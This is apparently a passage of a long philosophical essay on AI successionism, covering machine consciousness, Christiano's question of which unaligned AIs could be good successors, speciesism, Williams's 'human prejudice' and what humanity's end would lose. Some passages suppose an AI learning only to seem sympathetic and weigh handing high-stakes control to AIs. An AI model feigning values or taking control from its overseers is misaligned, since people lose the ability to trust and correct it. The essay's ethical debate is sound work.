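Asking the machines would not settle the question, because AI models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. A model could describe grief convincingly without ever having grieved. The theories of consciousness disagree so much that nobody can say with authority whether the chance of consciousness exceeds even the 12 per cent on which the earlier worked example depended.

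Ethicists have suggested ways to act without an answer. Klotz reports that John Danaher would grant moral status to anything that behaves like beings who already have it, and that Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza recommend treating a system as if it might be conscious when we are unsure. These rules are sensible for deciding how to treat a machine, but they would be reckless for deciding whether to let machines replace us. While we are unsure whether AIs are conscious, we have reason to be kind to them, and equal reason not to let them replace us, since there might then be no one left to experience anything.

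One danger is that successors would feel nothing, and another is that they would suffer. Klotz also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it might create suffering on an enormous scale.

Trying to find out whether our successors' lives would be worth having could itself do harm. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid mistreating them while also keeping them from threatening us. For example, engineers testing whether a new mind was safe might confine it, deceive it or rewrite its goals, and each test might wrong the mind if it was conscious.

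### When would an AI make a good successor?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up this question in a 2018 post, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI might still have goals well worth pursuing. He thought hardly anyone had studied which AIs would make good successors, and guessed that this was the most important question in moral philosophy at the time.

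He disagreed with people who feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. These people are thinking of AIs as children, he said, but comparing AIs to companies would be just as accurate. AIs might resemble an automated PepsiCo that spreads from star to star maximising something like profit, instead of filling the universe with their own strange kinds of art. He thought neither comparison was good enough to settle the matter.

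Christiano then described a successor he might accept, using a scheme that he called implausible. We would simulate the Earth and wait for a civilisation to evolve there, restarting the simulation if necessary. When its members were slightly less advanced than we are, we would show them the real world and hand them control. His reason was a version of the golden rule. If we turned out to be the simulated civilisation, we would want our simulators to do this for us. But he thought we should do it only for a civilisation that would do the same in our place, which we could test.

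The scheme gives the idea of a good successor moral content by rewarding generosity instead of intelligence. It does less to refute Yudkowsky than it first seems to, because creatures that evolved on a simulated Earth, lived in societies and turned out to be generous would probably share much of what he wants to preserve. The scheme would also be cruel if the simulated animals could feel, since a faithful simulation of evolution would include billions of years of hunger, disease and predation, and each restart would add more.

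A more optimistic essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues from total utilitarianism that unaligned AIs might matter a great deal. It suggests, citing a Twitter poll, that people who expect almost no value from such AIs are often picturing a paperclip maximiser. The poll is weak evidence, but the suspicion is reasonable. Developers train AIs on human writing and sell them to human customers, so an AI that cares only about paperclips is unlikely. An AI could also turn out to be more conscious than we are, or care more about the welfare of others than most people do. But a company may reward an AI for *seeming* sympathetic, and the AI may learn only to seem so, in which case its resemblance to us would be least reliable in the qualities that would make it a good successor.

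### Is intelligence good in itself?

If intelligence were good in itself, people would have less need to examine their successors, since more intelligent ones would be better in at least that respect. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 restatement of Land's argument, comes close to this view. It dismisses paperclips as dead residue and calls a universe devoted to growing intelligence and agency "the only process we know that can generate new value".

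Minds have created new things to value, such as symphonies. But people also needed intelligence to invent blackmail and nerve gas, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, a brilliant mind could want almost anything. Besides, a process that creates valuable things may be valuable only because of what it creates. To ask whether intelligence has final value, meaning value for its own sake, we have to set its products aside. Suppose there are two planets, each with a single computer that feels nothing. One computer plays noughts and crosses against itself, and the other plays chess better than any human. It is hard to see why the second planet would be better. If the chess computer enjoyed its games, the enjoyment would make its planet better, rather than the intelligence.

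The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more careful case for minds that grow in understanding, in a guest post for Forethought's newsletter. The blogger proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control or fixing today's values in place. People have made moral progress by listening to arguments, for instance about slavery. But Yudkowsky points out that a change counts as an improvement only by some standard, which a mind must already have. A paperclip maximiser that reflected for a thousand years would become better at making paperclips. Reflection therefore can't replace sympathy, because an argument about cruelty will move only a mind that already cares about suffering.

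Klotz instead questions whether intelligence helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and able to eat many things, and Klotz finds no evidence that cleverness helped. Larger brains may help individual birds survive, but he cites a study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues which found that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. He adds that only intelligence seems to have led a species to endanger itself, for example with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

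Some of these comparisons are unfair. Klotz compares horseshoe crabs, a whole family of species, with a single species of ape. He admits that we notice only the simple lineages that happened to survive. Intelligence may not be the only trait that endangers the species that have it. He praises cyanobacteria for their endurance, but some geologists think the oxygen they released helped to freeze most of the planet. As far as we know, general intelligence like ours has evolved only once, so nobody can say what usually happens to species that have it.

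He separates survival value from intrinsic value and allows that understanding and beauty may be worth having however briefly they last, so he doesn't claim that his evidence counts against the final value of intelligence, and it doesn't. But he also argues that even a well-aligned general AI would inherit our capacity for self-destruction. Anyone who wants machines to carry consciousness further into the future than we could has to show that the machines would outlast us.

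### Choosing once, in ignorance

After most mistakes, someone is left who can correct them, but Yudkowsky fears that if human values stop shaping the future, there will be "nothing left to want to bring it back". An irreversible handover therefore has to meet a higher standard than an experiment people can stop.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that our successors' lives would be good, worth 100, and a 10 per cent chance that they would be bad, worth −100. Handing over now has an expected value of 90 − 10 = 80. If people could instead wait, learn which kind of successor they had and hand over only to the good kind, the expected value would be 90, minus any value lost through the delay. So they should wait unless the delay would lose more than 10, even though handing over now already has a high expected value.

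If Roden is right that only disconnection can reveal what posthumans are like, then waiting would teach us nothing, and delay has drawbacks but no benefit. A laboratory trial wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a mind that depends on the laboratory has not disconnected. But people could still reduce their ignorance by learning more about consciousness, living alongside artificial minds for several generations and seeing how those minds treat weaker beings. They still couldn't be sure how the minds would behave once independent, but they would know much more than they do now.

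Christiano preferred to keep that time. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later analysis, also reports that he would still choose an aligned AI over an unaligned one that might be a good successor. People could then think for longer before doing anything irreversible, and could still hand over control later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, William MacAskill similarly recommends that society as a whole aim for a good way station instead of going straight for utopia. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over sooner, but wants AIs whose values can still change. Such AIs could correct their own mistakes, though humans might no longer be able to correct them.

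Waiting has risks too. If the AIs are conscious, keeping them under control for decades might wrong them, as Bradley and Saad's argument implies. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could also end humanity before it had any successors. People who think that risk is high have a reason to prepare successors early, but they can do so without giving them control. Klotz would put the burden of proof on those who want to build general AI, and the case for putting it there is even stronger when they also propose to let it run the world. We could learn a great deal about our successors, though never everything, before handing over control.

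## Is preferring human beings a prejudice?

Many people would want human beings to carry on even if they knew that artificial minds would be happier, kinder and wiser than we are, and even if they couldn't name anything that humans would do better. Critics call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism. If the comparison is right, people should try to overcome the preference, and much of the resistance to replacing humans is based on prejudice.

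The Australian philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, in defence of animals, and credited it to the psychologist Richard Ryder. *All Animals Are Equal* (Singer, 1974) opens with the Black Liberation movement and the other campaigns for equality that took it as a model. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer defined speciesism in 1975 as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He proposed that similar interests should count equally, whoever has them. Treatment can still differ, because interests differ. A pig has no interest in learning to read, so we don't wrong it by not teaching it. But if a burn hurts a pig as much as it hurts a child, Singer thinks the pig's pain matters as much as the child's.

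Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over the digital minds of the future. This stretches Singer's charge, because Singer was defending animals that already existed and were suffering. Unlike a caged hen, a mind that nobody has built has no interests that people can neglect. Once artificial minds exist, though, it will be fair to ask why a human's interests should count for more than theirs.

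### Marginal cases

People often answer by naming something special about humans, such as language, reason or self-awareness. The usual reply is known as the argument from marginal cases:

1. If every human matters more than every non-human, some difference between them must explain why.
2. Species alone can't explain it, just as race alone can't explain why one person should matter more than another.
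3. Some humans lack language, reason and self-awareness. Newborn babies do, and so do people with the most advanced dementia or the most severe brain damage.
4. Many animals share the capacities that nearly all of these people do have, such as the ability to feel pain.
5. So no capacity places all humans above all non-humans.

Artificial minds could make this argument harder to resist. Pigs cannot talk, but an AI might reason and use language better than any living human. Anyone who had defended human superiority by pointing to those abilities would then have to rank the AI above themselves. If they appealed to the capacity for pain instead, they would have to grant moral standing to pigs, and the AI's standing would depend on whether it could feel pain.

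Singer accepts the conclusion and judges each individual by the characteristics it actually has. He thinks killing is more serious when the victim is a person, meaning a self-aware being who sees herself as continuing through time. On this view, a human embryo is not yet a person, and someone in the last stages of dementia is no longer one. Many people find this hard to accept and want a theory that preserves these humans' moral standing.

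In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) says he long found Singer's charge that speciesism is a mere prejudice compelling, but came to think that Singer had failed to show it. He also thinks most of us aren't speciesists, since hardly anyone believes that Superman matters less than we do because he comes from Krypton. On Kagan's account, what counts is being a person or something that *could have been* one. He calls this modal personism, since philosophers use "modal" for matters of possibility. Suppose a man suffered brain damage at birth and never became self-aware. He could have been a person if the delivery had gone better, and a hen could not, so on this view he has a higher standing than a hen with similar abilities.

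Modal personism has trouble with some of the people it is meant to protect. McMahan (2015), in *On 'Modal Personism'*, considers humans born without the genes needed to grow a brain capable of a person's mental life. On his admittedly controversial view of personal identity, no person could have come into existence with such an organism. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities*, argues that our intuitions support Kagan less than they first seem to. Kagan himself is not confident that anyone can defend modal personism adequately. He hopes to go beyond "the mere appeal to brute intuition" and explain why it should matter what someone might have been. Roberts, in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that this can be done.

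In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2015), Singer replies that Kagan has misconstrued his argument. He also likens Kagan's proposal to an older view from natural law ethics, that an individual's interests count for more if typical adults of its species are persons. Philosophers have already criticised that view at length.

Even if modal personism succeeds, it gives people no reason to prefer humans to artificial persons. A self-aware machine would have the same standing as Superman. The theory might also include far more machines than Kagan would like. If engineers could have installed a person's mind on a computer that now runs a spreadsheet, in one sense that computer could have been a person. Kagan could answer that a different program would have been a different individual, but that reply closely resembles McMahan's objection about genes.

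### No view from the universe

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who died in 2003, defended a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from near the end of his life. He starts with the old belief that human beings matter to the universe. Renaissance Christians disagreed about whether man was splendid or wretched, but they agreed that his condition was of cosmic importance. Later writers such as Bertrand Russell looked at the size of space and concluded that we hardly matter. Williams thinks they were making a similar mistake. If the universe has no point of view, it doesn't regard us as unimportant either, just as a restaurant in a country that food inspectors never visit hasn't failed an inspection.

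Human beings are important from our own point of view, which Williams says is hardly surprising. When people hear that there are humans in a burning building, they try to rescue them before finding out anything else about them. To do so, they don't have to believe that the people in the building matter more to the universe than the mice do.

A critic will ask what about humans justifies preferring them. Williams asks in return why any other characteristic would be a better reason than being human. Singer gives special weight to self-awareness and rationality, and we do value these, partly because our whole way of life involves them. But we also value human beings. To Williams, someone who says it is simply *better* that the world should contain rational beings seems to imagine our best qualities "being cheered on by the universe".

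But this argument doesn't favor either side. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, from the College of Charleston, point out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. They don't need a cosmic standpoint any more than Williams does. The notes suggest that we can simply start from the belief that suffering is bad. That seems reasonable, since anyone who is suffering has a reason to want it to stop, whatever their species. Williams has shown that people can prefer humans without being superstitious, but not that the preference is a good one.

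Williams also attacks the imaginary impartial observer whom some utilitarians use to correct our biases. This observer takes on all the world's suffering and gives it equal weight. Williams says that this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who adequately grasped it and acted accordingly would destroy the planet. He intends this as a reason to reject the observer, whereas Ulrich Horstmann seriously recommended a similar destruction.

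*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu as replying that a proper observer would take on happiness as well as suffering. Grau, who defends Williams, thinks that anyone who felt all that agony would find little consolation in the pleasures. But an impartial judgment doesn't require anyone to feel everything. A nurse in a busy emergency department can decide fairly whom to treat next without sharing each patient's pain. Williams is right that nobody could live with an equal concern for everyone constantly in mind, and a sensible morality doesn't require this, but we can still use impartial judgments to check our decisions.

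### Could a racist say the same?

A racist could use much of this defence too. He could say that white people matter more to him, without claiming that they matter more to the universe.

Williams replies that racists have rarely argued like this. Some discriminated without defending it. When pressed for a justification, racists made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people. We don't support human rights by lying about other animals. "She's a human being" already seems to be a reason, and adding facts about language or technology doesn't strengthen it. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove we are free of prejudice, since a critic could say that a bias we can't put into words must go very deep.

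According to Grau, Savulescu objects that the difference is only an accident of history, since racists could drop their excuses and appeal to race alone, and defenders of humanity could start making bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't help him much, because we wouldn't think better of a racist who stopped giving reasons.

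Williams has a better answer. Other animals can't argue with us, so the only question we face about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves and he isn't listening. That failure to listen is an important part of racism, and an ordinary preference for humans over hens doesn't involve it.

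But the answer doesn't cover artificial minds that could argue their own case. Someone who asked only how we should treat *them* would resemble the white man in the example. Williams anticipated this. He said that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem". So his best reply to the comparison with racism works for the animals Singer had in mind, but not for the digital minds that Page accused Musk of slighting.

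A defender of humanity needs to say which loyalties are acceptable. A woman who gives money to a Welsh choir because she is Welsh favours her own group, and nobody minds. A landlord who turns away tenants because they aren't Welsh does wrong, even though he may be no more attached to Wales than she is, because he denies them a home they have as good a claim to as anyone else. Similarly, wanting humanity to continue is a prejudice only if it leads people to deny other minds something they are entitled to. Successionists and their critics disagree about whether artificial minds could be entitled to our place, so calling the preference speciesist doesn't settle the matter.

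### "Which side are you on?"

Williams ends with a series of stories about aliens. If hostile aliens wanted to eat us, he thinks we should simply defend ourselves, and that it would be "quite crazy" to argue about whether they had a right to do it. He finds kind aliens more troubling. Suppose they have had far more success than we have at running peaceful societies, and they offer to run ours. They would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and of whatever parts of our cultures they consider destabilising, and humans would survive but be obsolete.

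In the last story, the aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted, and they know our history well. They conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe "until we are removed". People who think morality consists of principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they felt reluctant, they could hardly be sure this wasn't another selfish bias. Williams says only one question then seems to be left, "Which side are you on?" He thinks loyalty to one's species is a moral idea we already use. We seldom notice it because no other creature on Earth can appeal to it on behalf of a different species.

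Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could find no alternative to removing us. But he said that if there really were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to stand by our species.

Savulescu said that a person might resist out of self-interest, even if morality required her to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether *morality* could justify resistance. Savulescu also thought we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. His theory makes moral standing a matter of degree, and he accepted that this gives cleverer people a stronger right to live. Many readers will find that implication more objectionable than the preference for humans that the theory was supposed to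 replace.

Impartial principles can give people grounds to resist the aliens, though Williams and Singer both write as if anyone who set aside loyalty to their species would have to accept the aliens' verdict. One such principle is that nobody may kill a person who threatens no one in order to make room for somebody happier. It doesn't refer to any species, and aliens could accept it as readily as we could. People who believed it could resist and still say that they were on the side of what is right. Their case would be weaker if humans were bound to go on doing terrible harm to others, which is how Singer describes the situation and how MacCormack describes our treatment of animals. Successionists usually argue instead that better minds would put the world to better use, and the principle rules that out as a reason for killing anyone.

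### Three claims about human beings

People who defend a preference for humans may be making any of three claims:

- **Humans matter more.** A human's pain or death is worse than the equal pain or death of any other being.
- **Humans may favour their own.** Even if other minds matter just as much, people may do more for humans, as parents may do more for their own children than for the neighbours'.
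- **Humans may refuse to make way.** Nobody may kill, sterilise or dispossess people on the grounds that others would make better use of the world.

The argument from marginal cases is an objection to the claim that humans matter more than other beings. The comparison with racism is an objection both to that claim and to the claim that humans may favour their own species. But even if both claims are false, people may still refuse to be replaced.

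Suppose a great scientist needs a heart transplant. A man may sincerely believe that her life is worth more than his and still refuse to give her his heart, so his refusal doesn't depend on thinking that he matters more. Nor does such a refusal depend on favouring one's own kind, since a hermit who dislikes people and prefers the company of his computer may also refuse to die for the sake of happier minds. An alien with no ties to Earth could support the hermit's refusal, just as we can object to a massacre in a country we have never visited.

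The same protection would extend to artificial minds. Humans could not delete an existing, peaceful community of them to make room for more human children. This makes it hard to dismiss the refusal to make way as speciesism. A racist wants a privilege for his group that he denies to others, whereas people who refuse to make way can offer everyone else the same protection.

This claim is also more limited than its supporters may want, because the right to refuse protects people from extermination much better than from obsolescence. It doesn't imply that humanity should last for ever, or that anything bad would happen if people freely chose to have no more children. Someone who thinks that would be a loss needs a further reason, such as G. A. Cohen's view that we should preserve valuable things that already exist. The right to refuse also doesn't entitle humans to stay in charge. A family may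 refuse to leave its house, but that gives it no right to run the town. If artificial persons came to outnumber us, they could reasonably ask for a say in how everyone lived together, especially if Negarestani is right that human standing is open to anything that can give and answer for reasons.

Sharing a world might be impossible even for minds that agreed about morality. Williams imagines benevolent aliens whose faces seem to seethe with worms and who want to live with us "rather closely". He suggests that the best we could do might be to sign a non-aggression pact and live at a distance.

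### Are other humans like family?

In *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025), Nina Panickssery argues that humans may favour their own. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes successionism because of "a preference toward my own kind", which she says biology has hardwired in her. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She complains that successionists deny this preference altogether.

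Her example is persuasive mainly because the proposal would do terrible things to people who haven't agreed to them, and less because those people are her family. A decent person wouldn't sterilise or kill a stranger's relatives to replace them with better people either, and we can condemn doing so without favouring anyone. To test partiality by itself, we need a case in which nobody gets hurt. Suppose a couple could either have a baby or, for the same money, pay for an artificial mind that would have a somewhat better life. Most of us think they may have the baby. This conclusion is more modest than Panickssery's, but it is enough to resist Shiller's suggestion that the decent thing would be to let humanity die out in favour of artificial minds.

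One reader told Panickssery that he also had a hardwired preference, for hurting people who opposed him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. He is right that biology alone doesn't justify a preference. Another reader replied that vengeful impulses interfere with our other aims, while a fondness for our own kind need not. The first answered that it could, if we filled the world with humans and left no room for conscious AIs. Both have a point, and how acceptable the preference is depends partly on how much it harms everyone else.

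Parents can defend favouring their own children by pointing to more than a feeling. They have raised those children, made promises to them and let them become dependent. Nobody has a relationship like that with eight billion people. Still, most people love particular humans, who need a human world to live in. A grandfather who wants his granddaughter to grow old among other people has a good reason to care whether humanity survives her lifetime. That reason is much weaker for humans who will live 100,000 years from now.

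Parents of adopted children show that this kind of love doesn't depend on shared genes, so the family analogy can't by itself exclude artificial minds. Savulescu makes a similar point about species by imagining we learned that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered. He regards species membership as a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and concludes that it can't be what we value. Grau replies that "human being" was an everyday idea long before anyone knew about genes, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human.

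If Grau is right, preferring humans differs from ranking carbon above silicon, which is what Page accused Musk of doing. But Grau's view also implies that an artificial mind that grew up among us and shared our life might become one of our own. His reply therefore helps defend the preference but makes it harder to use against every artificial successor.

Panickssery accepts that our descendants may change very gradually, provided that each generation endorses the next and nobody is being replaced at any particular moment. Her example is chimpanzees' ancestors turning into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. She might even accept a computer simulation in which her family and its descendants lived full lives at enormous speed.

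A reader replied that if she was content for her grandchildren to replace her, she was already a kind of successionist and they were "merely talking price". The reader ignored an important difference between the two stories. The chimps whose descendants became human had families and lived out their lives, but the chimps with the llamas lost their chance to have any descendants, however intelligent and good the llamas were.

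Partiality also allows people to act on a preference without requiring anyone else to share it. Panickssery acknowledges that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. So she can't show that the researcher at Faggella's symposium who didn't mind if no humans survived was mistaken. An AI might not share her preference either. She hopes that most people do, and that they will cooperate to prevent humanity's end. The researcher may decide not to have children, but his indifference doesn't entitle him to make that decision for her.

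### What partiality cannot justify

Parents may pay for their daughter's violin lessons while other children go without, but they may not break a rival's fingers before an audition or steal medicine from a sick child because their own has a cold. In some roles, they must also set their partiality aside. A judge can't hear her own son's case, and a court settling a dispute between a human and an artificial person would have to be equally impartial.

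Loyalty to humanity would not permit anyone to torture a conscious machine for fun, force it to work in misery or delete it to save a little electricity. It can't excuse factory farming either, and Williams never claimed it could. He thought concern for other creatures was part of a human outlook, and noted that we call such concern "humane". He also granted that opponents of speciesism are quite often right about particular policies towards animals, although he thought they condemned those policies within the wrong framework.

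Parents also owe their children more than they owe strangers, because they brought those children into the world. Engineers who built a mind that could suffer would have a similar responsibility for it, and preferring their own kind would not excuse them from it.

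## What would be lost if humanity ended or was replaced?

People have a right to refuse to make way for better minds, but that right doesn't settle whether the world would lose anything if humanity ended peacefully. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. He asks why it should matter so much that, in that case, others will outlive them. One answer is that the future could contain an enormous number of happy people. But on the total view, happy artificial minds would do just as well, so a critic of replacement needs a different answer.

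Philosophers trying to explain why humanity's end would be a loss have appealed to four things: the lives of people alive now, the valuable things that already exist, humanity itself, and our obligations to the dead. They were mostly thinking about extinction without successors, and an argument that works in that case may be much weaker if machines replace us and preserve parts of human culture, such as Bach's music.

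### If nobody came after us

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives that other people will lead after we die. He asks his audience to imagine living to a normal age but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks hardly anyone would say this made no difference because they wouldn't be there, so we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many people would decide whether to be sorry by weighing the love and joy that would end against the torture and injustice that would also end, although Todd May attempts something like that calculation.

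The news would also change how people spent their time. A cancer researcher, for example, might give up, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people for only a short while. She works happily today even though she expects to die before anyone cures the disease, so the prospect of everyone else dying would make her work seem pointless in a way that her own death doesn't.

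The people she loves would die suddenly in this case, which alone could explain much of the horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years but everyone can still live to a normal age. James's main character, an Oxford don, can barely enjoy books, music, food or wine any more, and the government opens porn shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them and stop caring about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

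If the conjecture is true, we are less selfish than we tend to think. Everybody now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In James's world nobody has to die any earlier than they would have. The only change is that no new people arrive, yet this seems a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own survival. Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, likewise treats such demoralisation as a response to a separate catastrophe, which we can understand without reference to our own deaths.

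A cynic could say that people in the infertile world are worried about having nobody to nurse them in old age. Scheffler answers by supposing that robots would look after them. He cannot believe that they would then face the end of humanity as calmly as we face our own deaths. Many readers will agree, but he admits that he is guessing about a situation nobody has been in, and some people might enjoy gardening as much as ever.

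Those who lost heart might also be making a mistake. Scheffler separates the claim that we would *care* less about our activities if we expected no successors from the claim that the activities would *be* less valuable. The conjecture directly supports only the first. But he thinks most of us accept both, because we wouldn't be satisfied with a drug that made us falsely believe people would come after us. He finds it implausible that work on earthquake safety would keep its full value in the infertile world, but is less certain about research on Bulgarian military history. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship probably would too.

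The claim about value raises a difficulty because humanity will certainly end one day. If the last generation's lives are barely worthwhile, then their parents were working for people who could make little of what they inherited, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including ours. Scheffler discusses a scene in *Annie Hall* in which a nine-year-old refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. Scheffler says that people need humanity to last only for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their deaths, not for ever, but he isn't sure that they have a reason for being content with that. His own exceptions suggest a better reply. If the last people can still relieve one another's pain and enjoy one another's company, their lives are worth something, and earlier generations did something worthwhile by making those lives possible. The last people might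 even find enough else to do that their lives went no worse overall, though they could still reasonably lament that nobody would follow them.

Toby Handfield thinks the strongest reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but he is reasonably confident that these will eventually become reasons to hasten its end. Our descendants might then have to choose between loyalty to their own projects and an impartial duty to die out. A successionist could not answer the partial reasons by showing that the world would be better without humans, because those reasons don't depend on what is best for the world. But they would mean little to anyone who didn't share the attachments.

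### Keeping what already exists

Scheffler observes that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen builds on a similar thought in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that exist, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. If an architect offers to replace a village church that has faded medieval paintings on its walls with a finer building, anyone who cares only about how much value the world contains should accept, and should accept again if a better architect comes along. Cohen thought this attitude left something out. He admitted that his own was "an expensive taste", because people who share it pass up more valuable replacements to keep the valuable things they already have.

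Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. In *particular* valuing, a person values the thing as the particular valuable thing it is. A tourist seeing a church for the first time can value it this way, and would be sorry if a better one replaced it. In *personal* valuing, a person values a thing because of its special relation to her. A woman may keep her grandmother's chipped teapot although it pours badly, but she can't expect the tourist to care about it. Cohen also considers, more briefly, the idea that people must accept some things as given.

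Nina Panickssery's preference for her own kind is personal valuing applied to humanity, so it gives people who don't share it no reason to preserve humanity. If humanity has particular value, as the church does, even they have a reason to preserve it, and the fair-minded aliens Bernard Williams imagined removing us would be making a mistake about value as well as offending our loyalties.

It isn't obvious, though, why a thing should have a stronger claim just because it already exists. Sass (2021) notes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a consequentialist can explain many cases like Cohen's by allowing historical significance to give a thing final value. On this account, the new church might have better windows but would not be better overall, because it would not be the place where villagers had married and buried one another for 700 years. This explanation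 supports preserving humanity less than it seems to, because a successionist could agree that human history is precious but argue that 100 billion happy minds would outweigh it.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of the bias and favours one he calls object-affecting conservatism. The name recalls the person-affecting view, and the explanation might work in a similar way. On the person-affecting view, a child who is never conceived has lost nothing. Similarly, knocking down the old church destroys something, but failing to build a finer one does not. If the analogy holds, humanity has a claim on us that better minds do not have until somebody creates them.

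Critics may worry that such a bias would have protected slavery or the absolute power of kings simply because they existed. But Cohen, a lifelong socialist, meant it to protect only what has value, and did not extend it to injustice. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also describes the bias as non-absolute, so a strong enough reason can override it. Institutions that mix good and bad are harder cases. A nobleman's estate might have had exquisite gardens and a private orchestra, and serfs whose work supported both. Someone with Cohen's bias could free the serfs and keep the gardens, but would have to give up the gardens if it were impossible to do both. MacCormack might say that human civilisation is like this estate, with slaughterhouses in place of serfdom. But people can close slaughterhouses and keep string quartets, so the reply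 works at least as well for humanity as for the estate.

### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Unlike a church, which can stand for 700 years, humanity survives only by constantly replacing its members, who rarely live past 100. To conserve humanity in Cohen's sense, people would have to value something more lasting than its members at any one time. In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The second is that humanity has final value, and trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value.

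People who want tigers to survive usually want the species to continue, rather than as many tigers as the forest can hold. If humanity is valuable for its own sake in a similar way, one billion people could preserve that value as well as ten billion, and no couple would have a duty to add to the total. This would also explain why so many people see extinction as much worse than a fall in population, without appealing to the trillions who might otherwise have lived.

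Frick also discusses the Intuition of Neutrality, the view that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. It appeals to people who reject a duty to procreate, and it might appeal to anyone who thinks that creating happy machines would not offset our losses. The philosopher John Broome objected that neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out losses that ought to count.

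| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 50 | never exists |
| Outcome B | 50 | 40 |
| Outcome C | 49 | 60 |

If adding Ben is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since the same two people exist in both and Ben gains far more than Ann loses. If C were worse than A, B would also be worse than A, because B is worse than C. But B is not worse than A, so C is not worse than A either. Yet Ann is worse off in C than in A, and the only other difference is Ben's existence, which we assumed is neutral.

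If adding artificial minds makes the world neither better nor worse, this neutrality could still cancel out some of the harm that a replacement would do to people alive today. Humanity's defenders would therefore be unwise to rest their case on neutrality alone. They can avoid this problem by arguing that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, because its loss would then count against a replacement whatever the new minds added.

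A sceptic can reply that a species is the wrong kind of thing to have such value because, unlike people, it can't enjoy anything or mind dying out. Once we have counted people, their friendships and their works, there may be nothing left for the word "humanity" to name. Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, believe that humanity is simply all living humans. It seems to her almost like a corporate entity, independent of its members. Supporters of an old football club think this way. The club may have changed its players, ground and shirt colours since the 1880s, but they would still be miserable if it folded, even if every current player found a better-paid job elsewhere. So people can value something that outlasts all its members. But the club may have no value apart from what it means to its supporters, and humanity's supporters would disappear along with it.

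The claim that humanity has final value is easiest to doubt if "humanity" means a biological species, since *Homo sapiens* could survive without most of what we admire in it. Final value more plausibly belongs to a long historical enterprise, with its languages, quarrels, songs and discoveries. But artificial minds could join that enterprise much more easily than they could join a species, so the most plausible version of the claim is also the least clear objection to their replacing us. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick asks at the end of his paper what the survival of humanity means, but gives no positive answer.

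### What we owe the dead

Jan Narveson would see nothing wrong with everyone agreeing to have no more children. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that this would wrong the dead. Earlier generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and deliberate extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that people who make a sacrifice for someone else's good entrust that person with a duty to get as much value from it as possible.

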